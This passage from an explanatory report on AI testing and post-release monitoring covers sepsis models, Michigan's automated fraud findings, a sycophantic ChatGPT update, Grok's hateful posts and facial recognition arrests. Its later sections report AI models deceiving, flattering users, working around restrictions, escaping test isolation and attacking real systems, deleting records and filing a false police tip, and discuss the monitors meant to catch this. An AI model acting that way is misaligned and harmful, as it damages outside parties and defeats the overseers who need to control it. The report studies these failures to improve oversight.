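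Other biases could hide a real benefit of testing. Companies may run more studies on riskier products, which would make tested devices look worse than they are. Ren and colleagues also adjusted for the kinds of problem reported for each device. If poor testing leads to faults, which lead to problem reports and then to recalls, this adjustment removes part of the effect they were trying to measure. Some of those reports were European safety notices, in which manufacturers announce corrective action, so a notice and a recall may record the same event.

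The association between missing studies and recalls is therefore probably real, but no one knows how much of it comes from the missing studies. The data are even less informative about which kind of study helps. Among recalled devices, those with a retrospective study averaged 1.9 recalls, and those with a prospective study averaged 2.0.

Reports about how people used a device, or failed to use it as the manufacturer expected, were among the most common for recalled devices. Manufacturers had recalled 12 of the 31 devices with such reports. A test on stored scans cannot find these problems because nobody uses the device during the test.

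Tinglong Dai of Johns Hopkins University, the senior member of Lee's team, told MedTech Dive that companies don't do clinical studies because the studies are "not required". He suggested that the FDA could revoke a device's clearance after five years if the company had produced no public clinical data or proof that the device works in practice. This proposal doesn't depend on the recall figures, because a device that is never recalled may still do nothing for patients, and only a clinical study would show that.

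### A sepsis model on new patients

One hospital model is a clearer example of a system that passed its developer's tests but performed worse than expected in use. Epic Systems sells the electronic records software that many American hospitals use. In 2018 it released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs and often kills. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. Neither recall study includes it because it was not an FDA-cleared device.

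About three years passed before outsiders published a test of the sepsis model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. With the alert threshold set at a score of 6, the model missed 1,709 of those cases, a sensitivity (share of cases caught) of 33%. It still raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%), and only about one in eight of those involved sepsis. Staff who receive that many false alarms may start to ignore all alerts.

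The model also had to find cases that doctors would otherwise have missed. It identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or about one for every 38 patients it flagged. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what each alert leads to. One earlier treatment might justify 37 unnecessary looks at a chart, but it would not justify 37 unnecessary courses of antibiotics.

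Part of the gap between these results and Epic's own came from the definition of sepsis. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the Michigan team said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considered imprecise. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic also dated the onset of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics or lab work. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it. It also used antibiotics as an input. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study in which researchers suspected that other inputs also encoded doctors' suspicions. Stored records contain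 many signs of what clinicians already suspected, and a model that picks them up can score well in a retrospective test without giving doctors new information.

A study of nine hospitals also found that the Epic sepsis model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once (University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*). Across the outside tests, the model's AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, and the Michigan figure was 0.63. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Because the results varied so much, a hospital could not have predicted the model's performance from a test at another hospital.

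#### What Epic did next

Epic disputed the criticism but rebuilt the model. *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the company adopted Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis. Epic released version 2 in 2022. Each hospital can now tune the model on its own past patients before switching it on.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested version 2 of Epic's model on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. Version 1 ran silently in the background, so they could compare the two on the same patients. Version 2 did better at all four, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 against 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1. Epic's own tests of version 2 had given 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the results supported the developer's figures. The favourable result is more convincing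 because Wong also led the critical 2021 study.

For the table, the researchers set each hospital's alert to catch 60% of the sepsis cases in the study.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
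| Share caught if excluded cases count as missed | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

A hospital that copied another's alert score could get a very different result. Epic advises against relying on the score during a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so the study excluded people who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. They still had sepsis, and the bottom row of the table, calculated from the figures above it, is closer to what a hospital would experience. Staff would also have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within 12 hours. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether fewer patients died.

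By August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the better version 2, but more than 100 organisations were still using version 1. Waymo can install new software on its whole fleet within weeks because it owns the cars, whereas patients benefit from lessons learned after a medical model's release only if their hospital acts on them.

### Monitoring and updates after release

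Few manufacturers describe how they will monitor a device once it is on sale. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found a surveillance plan for only 9% of FDA-registered AI tools. Some companies may have plans that they don't publish, but hospitals can't evaluate those. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care* points out that there is no central reporting requirement when faulty AI in hospital software like Epic's leads to poor care.

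Dolin and colleagues distinguish several reasons why a model may get worse even if no one changes it. The patients or equipment may change, as when a hospital buys a new scanner. A disease may become more or less common, as flu does with the seasons. Or the link between the inputs and the diagnosis may change, for example when doctors adopt new guidelines. The researchers propose checking first whether the data have changed, and then whether performance has fallen by more than a preset limit. A computer can check for changes in the patients or equipment every day, because it needs only the model's inputs. Detecting the other changes, or a fall in performance, is much harder because it requires knowing which patients had the disease.

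One hospital on its own will usually notice only a dramatic failure in its AI software. Suppose software for reading mammograms used to find 90% of cancers and now finds 85%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a hospital needs roughly 250 confirmed cancers. If one screening mammogram in 200 shows cancer, that means about 50,000 mammograms, or five years for a hospital that does 10,000 a year. The hospital also has to find out about the cancers the software missed, which may take years to come to light.

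Deploying a model can also distort the data used to evaluate it. In the Epic study, a patient counted as having sepsis only if doctors ordered both cultures and antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to order both, and the prediction then counts as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated the model's measured accuracy, though sepsis rates did not rise after the hospitals introduced it.

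FDA policy on monitoring is still mostly advisory or unfinished. In January 2025 the agency published draft guidance, which partly covers how and when manufacturers' applications should describe monitoring after release (RAPS, *FDA issues draft guidance*). Nearly two years later it is still a draft. The FDA put it on a second-tier list in an earlier agenda, but has now made finishing it a top priority for the 2027 fiscal year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

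The rules for updates are further along. The FDA completed its guidance on "predetermined change control plans" in December 2024 (King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance*). A manufacturer can describe in its original application which changes it expects to make and how it will test each one. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again. It might retrain its software on images from a new scanner, as long as the new version still finds 90% of the tumours in a fixed set of scans. This is a sensible way to let products improve, but the test has to cover whatever the update might break. Waymo's school bus fault also came from an update, and a fixed test without any buses would have missed it.

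Generative AI, which produces text or images, fits this system less well because its possible outputs are so varied. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to evaluate such devices before sale and monitor them afterwards. Its discussion paper proposes ranking them by how independently they act and how serious an error would be. *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026) broadly supports this approach.

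The most practical step so far is a contract that ECRI (2026), a healthcare safety nonprofit, announced on 3 December to monitor how AI devices perform in American hospitals. ECRI will collect 12 months of data from participating hospitals and publish the results on public dashboards. Pooling data addresses the problem of small numbers, since 20 hospitals could collect the 50,000 mammograms in three months. But ECRI will be recruiting hospitals until March 2027, and Yesil (2026) notes in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* that the project gives nobody new enforcement powers. Hospitals that volunteer may also be the ones that already monitor their software well. Marcus Schabacker, who runs ECRI, has urged hospitals to decide how they will detect failures and who has the authority to take a device offline (*ECRI says it will work with the FDA*, Health Data Management,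 2026).

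## Failures of chatbots and automated decisions after release

Recall figures show which medical devices manufacturers had to correct, but they seldom show how a fault got past the tests. Detailed accounts of individual failures often do. Michigan accused tens of thousands of people of fraud without doing a check that any trained clerk could have done. OpenAI tested an update to ChatGPT in several ways, but none of the tests measured the behavior that went wrong. A change to software already in use triggered the failure of xAI's chatbot Grok. American police arrested innocent people because officers relied too heavily on a computer's suggestion. More testing before release would have helped much more in some of these cases than in others.

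### Michigan's automated fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), a $47 million program that searched benefit records for signs of fraud. When an employer's report didn't match a claimant's, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. If no answer came within 10 days, or 14 for people who dealt with the agency on paper, it recorded a finding of intentional fraud. It did the same when a claimant ticked certain multiple-choice answers, even if she had also said any mistake was unintentional. In *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan noted that MiDAS was not programmed to determine whether anyone had meant to mislead the agency. Unless the claimant appealed within 30 days, MiDAS demanded payment and could then intercept her tax refund.

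Some of the errors were simple. One claimant, Kevin Grifka, had earned $9,407.13 in 2015 before losing his job in early February. The agency divided that sum by the 13 weeks of the quarter and concluded that he had earned $723.62 every week, including the weeks when he said he was out of work. Undark's *Government’s Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* (2020) takes this example from a lawsuit in which other plaintiffs described the same calculation. MiDAS also lacked some of the evidence it needed. Records from the old mainframe were missing or corrupted, and MiDAS could not read claimants' faxed forms because the agency stored them in a separate system.

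The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency later reviewed its fraud findings up to August 2015, which concerned 49,910 people. Among the cases that nobody appealed, the computer alone had decided 40,195, and the agency reversed 85% of them (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017). It reversed 44% of another 22,589 cases, which the computer had flagged and passed to an investigator. The better-known error rate of 93% comes from an earlier, partial review, which found that 20,965 of 22,427 cases were not fraud (Michigan Building Trades, *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims*, 2017). If all 22,427 were among the 40,195 cases decided by the computer alone, the agency reversed about three-quarters of the rest.

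In most reversals, the claimant had been overpaid but had not intended to cheat. The distinction mattered because Michigan's penalty for fraud could reach four times the overpayment. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency told Patti Jo Cahoo, the lead plaintiff in the federal case, to repay $7,095 and added a penalty of $28,380. Some reversals may also have cleared people who had committed fraud. The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that 72% of the reversals that year in cases with staff involvement concerned averaged wages. The agency reversed such findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which many employers were slow to do.

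Even so, an error rate anywhere near 85% is easy to detect. At 85%, a random sample of ten cases would include at least five wrong findings 99.9% of the time. The agency could have taken that sample in a shadow run on old cases that its investigators had already decided, or in the first week of use. Finding rare chatbot faults takes hundreds of thousands of tests, but someone who knew the rules could have found this fault in an afternoon. CSG, a consulting company that worked on the project, had recommended that an examiner review each decision the software proposed. The agency instead let MiDAS decide, and laid off hundreds of employees who had investigated fraud.

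The 44% error rate suggests that adding people to such a process isn't enough if they repeat the computer's reasoning. Staff who decided cases could use the same decision rules as the computer, and a person who divides Grifka's pay by 13 gets the same wrong answer. To be useful, a reviewer has to look at the evidence afresh, for instance by telephoning the employer. The two error rates aren't strictly comparable, because the cases that went to staff may have differed from the others.

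Warnings came soon after release. On 29 April 2014, an administrative judge threw out one finding and blamed "a glitch in the agency's new MiDAS system", according to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*. The state's Auditor General found that only 8% of appealed fraud findings survived (Michigan Public (2016)). But appeals settled only about 7% of all cases, partly because notices often went to online accounts that people had stopped checking or to addresses they had left. Meanwhile, the number of suspected frauds had risen about fivefold and the agency proclaimed the system a success, according to Charette's *Michigan’s MiDAS Unemployment System*. The agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015, almost two years after launch and 15 months after the judge's decision.

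MiDAS is a marginal example of AI. The federal court called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence" because it followed "logic trees", rules that officials had written, and learned nothing from data. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, lists it, but the European Union did not intend its AI Act to cover software that only carries out rules written by people. The case is good evidence about handing decisions to software without checking a sample of them, though not about faults specific to machine learning. A learned model would need that check at least as much, because nobody could read its rules in advance.

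It also offers little hope that liability will make up for light testing. In January 2024, more than eight years after the automatic findings ended, a state court approved a $20 million settlement (Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024)). About 3,200 people had joined the lawsuit. In a separate federal case, an appeals court ruled in 2023 that the plaintiffs could not sue two of the agency's supervisors (FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*). The four remaining plaintiffs had received notices and a chance to appeal before the state took any money, and no earlier case clearly made that process unlawful. The judges did not decide whether the notices were adequate.

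### A ChatGPT update that tested well

OpenAI did far more checking before it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered users and tended to validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them towards impulsive actions, which researchers call sycophancy. Most of what outsiders know about the cause comes from *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's unusually frank account of its own mistake.

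OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score a model's answers and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The signals cover such things as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people may also give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately.

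The combined model then went through OpenAI's usual review. It generally scored well on standard test questions, including those on behaviour. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, who spend hours talking to each new model, said that it "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI's release process included no test for sycophancy. The company had to weigh the favourable test results against the testers' vague unease, and it decided to release the model.

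One measure in the A/B test was how often users pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and OpenAI had just trained the model on that same feedback. A model trained to win approval will probably do well on a test of approval, whether or not its answers have improved. A larger sample would not have fixed this, nor would a slower staged release if the company had still measured only whether users were pleased. OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from a few days earlier, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A trial lasting several months might have shown users growing tired of the flattery or making worse decisions because of it, but only if someone had measured those things.

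A direct test for sycophancy would have taken little work. For example, a tester could have shown the model a weak business plan twice, once as the user's own work and once as a competitor's, and compared the verdicts. Running a few hundred such pairs on the old and new versions would probably have revealed a change that was obvious to users within days. OpenAI had reason to write such a test, because its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it. OpenAI researchers were also working on emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

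Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post about OpenAI's account, thought the biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and A/B results over the people who had talked to the model. That is fair, but how useful their unease was as a warning depends on how often they had felt the same about updates that turned out well. If they were uneasy about half of all updates, blocking every one of those would have stopped a lot of good work. OpenAI didn't publish that record. It could still have taken a few days to investigate the testers' concerns before deciding whether to release the update.

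OpenAI's post-release monitoring worked much better than Michigan's. The company watched early use over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. That night OpenAI changed the model's instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then said it would treat issues such as deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a release, even when the A/B results looked good. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, let some volunteers try certain models early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. These changes are sensible, but such behaviour has remained difficult to measure. For example, OpenAI's forecast of emotional reliance for GPT-5.4 was too low.

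Plaintiffs in later lawsuits allege that conversations with GPT-4o contributed to far more serious harm, including suicides. The April update neither proves nor disproves these allegations. OpenAI acknowledged that behaviour like the update's raises concerns about mental health, but its account does not report that the withdrawn version injured anyone. The update also could not have caused every harm blamed on GPT-4o. The AI Incident Database includes an allegation that the model reinforced a California man's delusions before he attempted suicide. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, dates that event to 28 March 2025, almost four weeks before the update.

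### Grok's antisemitic posts

At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, changed some of the software around Grok, the chatbot that replies to posts on his social network X. Grok then posted antisemitic comments, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The change was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot's replies. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes the company's apology, which said the update had unexpectedly brought back old instructions affecting how Grok interpreted users' posts. xAI said it had removed the old code and restructured the system, and it published the new instructions.

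The company also described the cause as "independent of the underlying language model" (Firstpost's *Elon Musk's AI firm issues apology after Grok chatbot praises Hitler*). But Musk wrote the same day that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem through Grok's instructions, and that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", as Maginative reports. Both accounts could be partly right, because a model that has learned from a lot of hateful text may behave acceptably under one set of instructions and terribly under another. Outsiders cannot tell how much the model and its instructions each contributed, because only xAI has the code and the model.

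On either account, xAI needed to retest the whole product, with the instructions it would run under, before the change went live. If xAI's account is correct, even a perfect test of the language model alone would have missed the fault. xAI could have first had the updated Grok privately answer 300 old posts from X, many of them provocative. If one reply in 100 was now hateful, the test would have had about a 95% chance of producing at least one hateful reply. The real rate is unknown, but such a test could run in minutes. xAI could also have applied the change to only 1% of Grok's replies for the first few hours.

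The retest has to cover more than the part that changed. Waymo's school bus fault came from an update to a different part of the software, and in OpenAI's April update, changes that looked good separately did harm together. Developers cannot repeat months of red teaming every time they edit a line of instructions, but they can run a short, fixed set of tests after every change and keep the long ones for new models. The short set should also check behaviour that nobody meant to alter.

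Grok's failure was also unusually visible because the bot posts in public. While xAI was removing the posts, it credited "the millions of users on X" with helping it identify problems quickly, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025). If a private chatbot developed the same fault, only the person in each conversation would see it, so its developer would have to rely on its own monitoring or on complaints and might well take longer than 16 hours to react.

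### Wrongful arrests after facial recognition searches

Police use facial recognition software to compare a picture of an unknown suspect with a database of known faces. The software returns the faces that look most similar, even if the suspect is not in the database. If a program wrongly matched a stranger only once in 100,000 comparisons, a search of 10 million photographs would still produce about 100 false matches. Even with very accurate software, a match is therefore only a lead for investigators to follow up.

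Kimberlee Williams was arrested in Oklahoma on 23 June 2021 on a warrant from Maryland, a state she had never visited. Software had flagged her as a possible match for a woman seen on security footage making fraudulent bank withdrawals. She spent six months in jail, according to *Kimberlee Williams Wrongful Arrest* by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represents her. The ACLU says police relied on the match and a visual comparison of the pictures. In a letter to one of the police departments, ACLU (2026) called that combination "categorically insufficient" for an arrest. The ACLU's letters also allege that an unknown third party had run the search and that investigators concealed it from the court (StateScoop).

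Police arrested Robert Dillon in August 2024 after a man tried to lure a child at a restaurant in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, more than 300 miles from Dillon's home in Fort Myers. An employee of the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office had run grainy surveillance pictures through a face database, which returned Dillon as a possible match, and a restaurant worker had then picked his photograph from a lineup (ACLU of Florida). Prosecutors later dropped the charges, and Dillon sued in June 2026. ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach* says the warrant application left out that the suspect was a "regular" at the restaurant, that Dillon had told police he had never been to the town, and that a search of licence plate cameras had not found his car anywhere near it. These are his lawyers' claims, which the agencies may dispute in court.

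The complaint also reportedly alleges that the software gave Dillon a score of "93%", which the lead officer treated as near-certain identification (Recording Law's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Facial Recognition Arrest* (2026)). A similarity score measures how alike two faces look. The probability that they belong to the same person also depends on how many faces the software searched and whether the culprit was among them. The lineup was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the software had chosen Dillon for his resemblance to the man in the video, and a witness who remembered the culprit's face could easily pick him for the same reason. The evidence that didn't depend on his appearance, which included his address, his car and the suspect's habits, all suggested that he was not the culprit.

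Someone needed to look for independent evidence before asking for a warrant, and no accuracy test of the software before its release would have ensured that. A police force can require this step in a written rule. It could also test its whole procedure before adopting the software, by giving detectives files from solved cases, some with a convincing false match, and counting how many detectives would ask for the wrong person's arrest.

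How people describe the cause affects which remedy they look for. *Florida Man Wrongfully Arrested After Faulty AI Facial Recognition Match* (2026), an entry in the AI incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, attributes the harm to the system's erroneous match. Dillon's lawsuit focuses on three law enforcement agencies, which he alleges lacked sufficient safeguards (Good Morning America). Both accounts are right about the sequence of events, since there would have been no arrest without the false match. Better software would make false matches rarer, but the remaining ones would still lead to arrests if officers trusted them, and officers might trust better software more. A rule requiring independent evidence protects people even when the software is wrong.

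The danger was already well known when police arrested Dillon. Robert Williams had sued Detroit more than three years earlier, in April 2021, over a similar arrest. The ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit* describes an unreliable lineup in that case too, and the city's lack of a facial recognition policy at the time. Local reporters have since documented a second wrongful arrest in the Jacksonville area, of a North Carolina man who spent weeks in jail over a stolen car (WOKV).

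### What case reports can and cannot establish

A well-documented case proves that a failure is possible and shows how it happened, which is often enough to act on. Even if disasters like Michigan's are rare, another state that wants to automate fraud findings should check a sample of those findings first. A single case can also refute a general claim, such as that good A/B results show that an update is harmless.

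Case reports don't show how often a failure happens. According to the ACLU of Maryland, by April 2026 Kimberlee Williams was the fourteenth person publicly known to have been wrongfully arrested in the United States because police relied on a false face match. The true number is probably higher, because a suspect who never learns that police used the software cannot complain about it. Nobody has published how many searches led to arrests, so the share that were wrongful is unknown. Michigan is the exception among these cases, because the agency reviewed all its unappealed findings and could calculate an error rate.

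The selection of cases also distorts failure records. Atherton, who compiles the AI Incident Database's roundups, explains that a cluster of entries from Kosovo in mid-2026 arose partly because he had searched for local reports there. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. The failures that reach the news also tend to be public, dramatic or the subject of a lawsuit, so minor errors, such as a chatbot's slightly bad tax advice, are less likely to be reported.

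These reports also cannot show how many failures testing prevented. When testers find a fault and engineers fix it before release, it usually harms no one and does not appear in the news or a database. A developer with one public failure a year may have prevented 99 others or none, and the reports would look the same. Judging testing only by the failures it missed would make it seem never to work.

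Hindsight makes a missing test look more obvious than it was. A test for flattery seems elementary now that people know an OpenAI update made a chatbot flatter its users, but before release it was one of thousands of tests the company might have written. It is fairer to judge the people in charge by what they had reason to do at the time. Michigan's officials did worst by that standard, because a consultant had advised them to have examiners review the decisions and judges had told them that the findings were wrong. OpenAI had a weaker warning, though its own staff had raised the risk. Nobody at xAI could be expected to foresee that old instructions would make Grok praise Hitler, but a routine retest does not require foreseeing the particular fault. A developer that only adds tests for past failures may still miss new ones.

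## Failures found in testing and limited use

Faults that testers catch before release rarely become public, but those in GPT-6.1 Astra did. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October 2026, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not, after The Wall Street Journal broke the story. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) reports that it had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond its instructions without checking back. Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* reports that it had also become more persistent in completing tasks. Persistence makes an agent more useful, but also more likely to look for a way past a restriction.

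Nobody can measure how much harm the decision prevented, since the public never used the model. The tests may have exaggerated the problem, as safety tests did in Hsu and Arnesen's study. But if stopping the release was a mistake, it was probably a small one. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on 17 November, about two to seven weeks after GPT-6.1 would have gone on sale. OpenAI had said it would build later versions on the same base model, so it kept most of the work.

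OpenAI's tests had not stopped the release of its previous model, GPT-6 Astra. On the day OpenAI confirmed its decision to scrap GPT-6.1, Britain's AISI reported that Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. Astra often appeared to recognise the simulation, but it also attacked targets that it had described as real (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). GPT-6.1 may have been worse than Astra, or OpenAI may have raised its standard between the two models. Either way, one stopped release does not show how many faulty models the tests let through.

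Tests also slowed GPT-6 Astra. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had "critical" cyber capabilities. It expanded its testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). No incident report would mention this delay, because it resulted from uncertainty about the model's capabilities rather than a failure.

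Jackson thinks OpenAI probably made the right decision about GPT-6.1 but objects that the decision was OpenAI's to make. Some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models, and rivals had an incentive to take advantage of the delay. A company under more financial pressure might have released the model, and outsiders might never have learned about the test results. Since November, four outside organisations have been assessing OpenAI's alignment work, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They could make it harder to hide a bad result, but checking the evidence does not by itself give them the power to block a release.

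### A long-running model that staff tried first

A few months earlier, OpenAI had found that its tests could miss this kind of behaviour. It had given some staff an experimental model that could work on its own for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, while this one often kept trying and sometimes worked around it. In one case it was told to post some results only on the company's internal chat, but it followed a public benchmark's instructions instead and posted them on the open web.

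Existing evaluations missed these failures partly because they were designed for shorter tasks. Many safety controls check one action at a time, but in a session lasting days, every action can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to something nobody would have approved. OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions in long sessions, which a ten-minute test cannot reveal.

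OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to retain instructions for longer, and it built a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it until the user has looked at what happened. It then replayed a small set of the sessions in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI then gave staff limited access again and observed no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks up to 20 July.

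This is good evidence that limited deployment can work as a test. Staff found failures that the existing evaluations had missed, before any customer had the model. The case also supports Trager's doubt about whether lessons carry over between systems, since experience with models that gave up had not prepared OpenAI for one that kept trying.

OpenAI's account is weaker evidence that it solved the problem. The company has an interest in concluding that the episode "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". It doesn't say how many people used the model, how many sessions they ran or what share went wrong, so the weeks without failures are hard to interpret. They would be much stronger evidence after 30,000 sessions than after 300. The replay tested the safeguards on the same failures that had prompted them. OpenAI also gives no numbers for its more important claim, that better results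 on the new tests led to safer behaviour in real use.

The account also covers only failures that somebody noticed, and OpenAI could mostly undo those. It could not fully undo the public post. OpenAI closed it quickly, but other people working on the benchmark had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cited it. That did no harm and arguably some good, but it would have been harmful if the post had contained a customer's data.

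### Tests that reached real systems

On 21 July, the day after publishing that account, OpenAI disclosed a much more serious incident. During internal cybersecurity tests, its models had broken out of an isolated environment and compromised parts of the company's research systems. They had also broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to target it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models were running with reduced safeguards so that testers could see their full cyber abilities. Reducing safeguards makes sense for this purpose, because a filter that blocks attacks also hides how capable a model is. However, the version being tested can then be more dangerous than the one on sale, with little except isolation to protect outsiders.

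Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own on 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and later found a fourth. In each, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. The instructions said that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The table draws on the longer assessment Anthropic published in September.

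| Model | Runs | What it did | How it interpreted the situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into outsiders' systems after it was unable to abort the task | Not yet studied in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company with a name like the fictional target's, copied user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
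| Internal research model | 1 | Broke into unrelated accounts, then stopped | Decided that the internet was a replica, then realised that it was real |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, and got into a security company's database | Repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was not |

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour by the models, which seemed to have believed they were in a simulation. It had changed its view by September, after researchers reran Mythos 5 from various points in the session with edits to what it saw. Making it clearer that the systems were real hardly changed what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same material without the earlier context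 were much more likely to recognise it as real. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and that it had been reckless. The research model's decision to stop also became less reassuring, because it continued the attack in most reruns.

The first explanation stood for about six weeks, and Anthropic now says it relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Both explanations are partly right. A closed connection would have protected the outsiders, but the model would still have been willing to do harm, and Anthropic might not have found out.

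#### Months before anyone noticed

The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find it until August, after it had released several newer models. The incidents occurred during routine pre-release evaluations, so Anthropic probably already had a record of Mythos 5's attack when it released that model in June. A test can inform a release decision only if somebody examines what the model did, and looking at the final score may not be enough.

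Anthropic first used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a group of transcripts that also involved internet access, which the company found while gathering material for METR. METR is now investigating all four incidents for an initial eight weeks, four times as long as it had to evaluate Mythos 5.1 before release. Anthropic's staff may share confidential information with METR.

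Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. This result is somewhat reassuring, but a search that misses half of all such incidents would still have about a 6% chance of finding all four. The evidence is weaker if Anthropic designed the search with those four in mind.

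The review looked for the worst cases, and less severe ones emerged later. On 9 October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, it had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal. In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune and The Business Times. The damage could have been worse if a detective had followed up on the tip.

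#### Other causes and other companies

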